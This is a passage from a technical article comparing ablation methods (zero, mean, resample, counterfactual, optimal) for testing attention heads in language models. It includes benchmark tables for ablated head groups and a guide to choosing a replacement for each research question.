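| 1.5B, base-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, base-model heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
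| 7B, trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, the reasoning heads matter most on AIME and the base-model heads matter most on GPQA and AMC. Some of these differences are tiny. The fall from 30.0 to 26.6 on AIME is one problem out of 30. In the larger model, zeroing any of the three groups raised the 2024 AIME score by at least 10 points, so either those scores are very noisy or the heads were hurting performance.

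The zeros across the trivia row are the most suspicious result. Losing some general knowledge shouldn't make a model fail every competition problem. The trivia heads may do basic work that all text requires, or they may write constants that the rest of the model depends on. Mean ablation would help distinguish these explanations, but the mean-ablation pilot covered only the other two groups.

In that pilot, mean-ablating either group lowered the AMC score by about 10 points. With zeros, the drops were 7.2 and 13.2 points, which also average about 10. Zeros therefore separated the two groups but don't look harsher than means here, though this comparison is rough because the starting scores differ and the groups may not contain the same heads.

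That lack of separation isn't a strong reason by itself to avoid means, because the two groups may really be about equally important on AMC. A better reason is that it's hard to build a sensible average for such varied problems. The paper calls the ablation a sensitivity test, states that zero is not treated as the uniquely correct value, and leaves resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation to future work.

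### What if the model has seen zeros before?

Training with dropout can make zero less off-distribution. Li and Janson argue that zero ablation then accurately measures lost information, because later layers have learned to treat a zero as missing information rather than as evidence of some other input.

They don't recommend training models with dropout for interpretability. Dropout trains a network to keep its loss low when parts are missing, so the network spreads each computation over more components. Zeroing one component then does little damage, and its low score is accurate, but it becomes harder to locate any computation in the model. Retraining an existing model with dropout doesn't help either, because it produces a different model from the one the researcher wanted to study.

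Ordinary dropout also does little to train a model to work without a head. Attention dropout zeroes a head's output only at scattered positions, and dropping individual numbers almost never zeroes the whole output. If dropout removed each of the 64 numbers in a result vector independently with a probability of 10%, it would remove all 64 about once in $10^{64}$ cases. Training would therefore adapt later layers only to slight damage in a head's output.

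Zero ablation would be a fairer test of single heads, though not of circuits, in a model trained with whole heads randomly switched off. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a 10% chance of being dropped, training would typically remove 11 to 18 at a time, but testing a 26-head circuit means removing the other 118.

### Choosing a replacement for the question

Some recent studies use more than one replacement. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* uses means for its main results and repeats them with zeros as a harsher check, partly because its method for finding heads already measures contributions relative to a mean. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) fixes its sets of heads first, then tests each set by removing it and by swapping activations in two directions. It reports how the effect changes, without assuming that one circuit will be right under every method. Agreement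 across methods is reassuring, but when they disagree, the researcher still has to decide which question the study was meant to answer.

| Research question | Suitable replacement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What will it cost to delete this head and put nothing in its place? | Zero | The cost may be mostly a lost constant, which a bias could restore for free |
| Which components produce the behaviour from scratch, including everything they always write? | Zero | The answer depends on where the model stores its constants, and many zeros together can disrupt the components that remain |
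| What makes the model handle this task differently from ordinary text? | Mean over general text | The average may be unlike any output the head produces on the task |
| Which heads carry information that differs between the task's prompts? | Mean over the task's prompts, matched by position | It hides anything the prompts have in common, and the average itself may be atypical |
| Which heads carry one particular fact, such as which name is repeated? | Counterfactual | Someone has to design the paired prompts, and other useful information stays in |
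| Does the result hold when the head writes something it really writes elsewhere? | Resample, with many draws | The inserted output can promote a specific wrong answer or contradict the rest of the prompt |
| How much loss is unavoidable if the head can't respond to the prompt? | Optimal | The constant may bring unused mechanisms into play, and finding it takes extra training |
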